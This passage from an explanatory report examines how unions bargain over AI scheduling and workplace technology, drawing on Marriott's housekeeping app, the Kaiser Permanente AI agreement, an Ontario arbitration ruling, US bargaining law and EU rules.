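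Procedural clauses give the union notice, consultation, access to records or a chance to reopen talks. They do not rule out any rosters, so the optimizer can choose from the same ones after the notice period as before, unless the union uses the time to win something more. These clauses may still matter to workers. In the American survey, members with clauses on notice, explanation, access or correction were more likely to feel that they had a say over technology, while limits on data and the right to dispute decisions showed no such link. These findings are correlations, and members may feel they have a say without having one.

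Notice clauses usually apply to new technology, but an employer can change what an AI agent does without installing anything. The café's owner could tell the same agent to give more weight to wages, or the vendor could replace the model behind it. A clause could cover these changes by requiring notice of any change to the agent's objective, instructions, model or data. The parties could detect unannounced changes by keeping the staffing data for a few past weeks and having the system schedule those weeks again every month. With an AI agent, they would need to compare several runs each time.

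### The hotel app that sent cleaners from floor to floor

A badly designed app at Marriott helped bring about one of the strongest procedural clauses. The app told hotel housekeepers, whose union is UNITE HERE, which room to clean next. Fortune reported that it sent them back and forth between floors, past messy rooms down the hall, and that they worried their bosses would discipline them for falling behind.

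Marriott workers in eight cities went on strike in 2018, partly over workplace technology. The contract they won requires management to give 165 days' notice of new technology. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* explains that their union, UNITE HERE, negotiated a process instead of terms for each device. The process, called midcycle bargaining, applies whenever the employer intends to introduce new technology while the contract is in force. The union has used it more than a hundred times. Aramayo, testifying for UNITE HERE before a US Senate committee, said it had produced around one hundred agreements covering hundreds of workplaces. Contracts with such language now cover over two-thirds of the union's members.

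This approach suits AI agents because nobody has to predict what the technology will do. The hotel's duties are also part of the contract, so the union can normally file a grievance if the hotel skips them. But the figures come from the union and cover negotiations, not their effects on work. Neither source compares how far housekeepers walk, how many rooms they clean or how often managers discipline them before and after such an agreement.

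Notice alone might not have revealed the problem with the app either, because a description of an app that assigns rooms efficiently sounds harmless. The housekeepers discovered the problem by using it. A trial on a few floors, followed by a second round of talks before the app reached the rest of the hotel, would have been more likely to reveal it.

### What Kaiser Permanente and its unions agreed

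Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit that provides health insurance and care, has had a formal partnership with its unions since 1997. In 2025 it negotiated over AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its more than 240,000 employees. Seventeen representatives from each side met six times, for two to three days each, and settled the text on 22 August. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed these sessions and the unions' private meetings, but not management's, for *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Kochan had presented ideas on worker involvement to both sides before the talks, and the agreement draws on them. The paper is therefore more reliable on how the parties argued than on how good the agreement is.

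Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) sets up a task force with five members from each side. The task force shares information and makes recommendations about planned projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regions. It may discuss the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline, but the text gives it no power to stop a project. The agreement also calls for Kaiser's more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers to propose uses for AI.

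A stronger paragraph requires Kaiser to inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance. A union can pursue a dispute over this notice only through the procedures in its local contract. If a hospital already records how long nurses spend with each patient, and an agent starts using those times to assign shifts, the hospital could argue that it owes no notice under this paragraph because the monitoring already existed and the new system assigns work. The union would then have to rely on its ordinary right to bargain over the impact, which the agreement leaves in place.

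Kochan and colleagues explain how the wording became so cautious. The unions wanted staff involved from the "inception" of a project, meaning when someone first defines the problem. Managers agreed that early involvement could help, but one warned that "inception" was hard to define and could lead to many grievances. The two sides also disagreed about whether staff could "override" an AI recommendation. Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make their own decisions, and union members asked about everyone without a licence. The final text calls for "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but leaves open who decides what is appropriate. Kochan and colleagues conclude that this opening part of the agreement sets no "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

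The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools already in use. Managers said this might not be feasible, partly because Kaiser's regions and units buy technology separately. This should have worried both sides, because an employer can't reliably give notice of new AI tools if it can't list the ones it has.

The talks on pay then broke down. The Alliance struck for five days in October 2025, one of its unions struck for four weeks early in 2026, and Kaiser withdrew from national bargaining in February. Even so, the parties attached the AI agreement to each local contract. On 16 April, Kaiser Permanente announced that members had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 employees (*Alliance unions ratify new contracts*, 2026). OFNHP (2026), a union of nurses and other health workers in the Alliance, told its members that putting more terms in the local contract would strengthen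 the union's ability to enforce them through grievances, and that the Alliance-wide partnership programmes would continue in a separate addendum.

The task force was due by mid-August 2026, counting from Kaiser's announcement. In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading an internal project tracker to make AI pilots visible across the organisation. This would give the unions part of the list they had asked for. Neither account reports that the agreement has changed any project, which is unsurprising so soon after ratification.

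### Why an Ontario board refused a notice clause

In Ontario, hospital workers can't legally strike, so an arbitration board sets the terms of a new contract if the two sides can't agree. Grievance arbitration, by contrast, interprets an existing contract. In 2026 the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked such a board for a clause requiring hospitals to notify the union whenever they anticipated using AI. The contract covered 14,000 technical and other health professionals at 57 hospitals. The Ontario Hospital Association represented the hospitals.

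The board refused on 17 August. According to Canadian HR Reporter, it saw no need to change the contract's article on technological change, because the wording was broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

Although the ruling went against the union, the union can quote the board's view that the article covers AI if a hospital later introduces an AI scheduler without following the article. But the old article will help only in the situations it was written for. Some such articles apply only when a change displaces staff, so they would not require notice of a program that gave everybody worse shifts but displaced nobody. The contract expires on 31 March 2027, so the union can soon ask again, perhaps with examples from hospitals where the existing wording failed.

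Employers elsewhere in Canada have given a different reason for refusing, according to Crystal Braunwarth, a union official in British Columbia. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) quotes her as saying that employers won't negotiate because "no one knows what it is yet, and it's moving too fast". That would be a fair objection to a detailed technical rule that might be obsolete within a year, but it is a poor one to a notice clause, which is most useful when nobody knows what is coming. It is also hard to reconcile with the Ontario ruling, because if AI is too new to write rules about, a clause written before it arrived is unlikely to have covered it well. Braunwarth's union, which represents film and theatre workers, already has a contract that defines AI and limits some of its effects.

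### Speed, cost and expertise

Kaiser's managers most often said that they wanted to evaluate, buy and introduce tools quickly. They doubted that busy union representatives could assess unfamiliar technology in time, and they worried about confidential negotiations with vendors. The union side replied that late involvement also causes delays, and described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking the people who would use them. Both sides can be right, because consultation delays the purchase but may prevent expensive repairs later.

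Replacing the café's fixed Saturday roster of five with a roster of three and paid call-ins would save $48 a week, so a 165-day notice period would cost the owner about $1,100. The workers would welcome that delay, but they would be less happy if the same notice period delayed a correction to a program that had been underpaying them.

Long notice periods also suit machinery better than software. If a vendor updated an agent every month, five updates would be waiting at any time under a 165-day rule. The parties could instead base the notice period on each update's effects. The employer would run the new version on past weeks and compare its rosters with the old version's. An update that left rest periods, regular days and weekly hours about the same could go ahead at once, and one that worsened any of them by more than an agreed amount would trigger talks. This would give the employer more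 flexibility, but it would miss any harm the parties had left out of the comparison.

Unions would need technical help to negotiate such a test and check its results. In the European survey, 19% of respondents were bargaining over a right to advice from an outside data expert, and another 60% wanted to. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to prove that it needs one. According to Canadian HR Reporter's summary, CUPE's bargaining guide warns that no single "AI clause" can protect workers and advises local unions to review the whole contract and add protections over several rounds of bargaining.

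These provisions don't help workers without a union contract. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and the lack of contracts is especially a problem in retail, where scheduling software is common.

### What the American duty to bargain covers

The federal duty to bargain covers "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which plainly includes the shifts that a program assigns. Whether it covers the choice of program is less clear, because employers can make some business decisions alone and need bargain only over their effects on staff. An employer could argue that the weight its software gives to labour costs is one of those decisions. A union could then insist on discussing the rosters but not the objective that produces them. Kaiser's unions avoided this problem because their partnership with the company already included discussion of strategic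 matters that employers are not legally required to negotiate.

The same duty requires an employer to give the union information it needs to bargain or handle a grievance. A union could ask for past rosters, the rules in the software and the reasons recorded for each change. Employers can object that some material is confidential, but they usually have to offer a compromise, such as letting an expert inspect it under a promise of secrecy. Employers can't hand over material they don't have, so a union should ask for access in its own contract with the employer before the employer signs with a vendor.

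A broad management-rights clause can weaken the duty to bargain. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the duty, decided that an employer could make a change alone if such a clause covered it. In December 2024 the Board returned to an older test, under which a union loses its right to bargain only by clearly and unmistakably giving it up. A clause that lets management "determine schedules" would probably allow an employer to introduce a scheduling agent without bargaining under the 2019 test, but not under the older one. Since the Board's majority tends to change with the presidency, a union is safer with a contract that expressly mentions automated scheduling.

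Under either test, the employer can usually still act alone after a genuine deadlock. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, urges Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act, whose measures include new fines for employers that break labour law.

### What EU law adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive has the most detailed rules on algorithmic management, but they protect only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must disclose the main factors their automated systems consider and the weight of each, which comes close to disclosing the objective. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. A human must make any decision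 to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. That rule might have hampered lockouts like those in New York, though a platform could argue that a manager had made a single decision covering all workers.

The directive also gives workers' representatives a right to an expert's help, which the platform must pay for if it has more than 250 workers in the country. These rights don't extend to a barista employed by an ordinary café. Brunnerová and colleagues describe a 2021 Spanish law that covers employees in general. It requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules and instructions in any algorithm that affects working conditions, but doesn't give the representatives a veto.

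The AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. A scheduler that used only sales forecasts and availability might fall outside the task-allocation category, although its rosters could still leave the barista without childcare. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest, so a union negotiating a short contract should not rely on them. The Act's ban on software that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

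Data protection law partly addresses the problem of managers who approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally protects people from fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. A worker could argue that the same applies to a recommendation to dismiss her, even if a manager signed the dismissal letter.

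Both the AI Act and the data protection rules allow collective agreements that protect workers more than the law requires. A union can therefore treat the legal duties as a minimum and negotiate terms they lack, such as a limit on how often an agent may change a person's working days.
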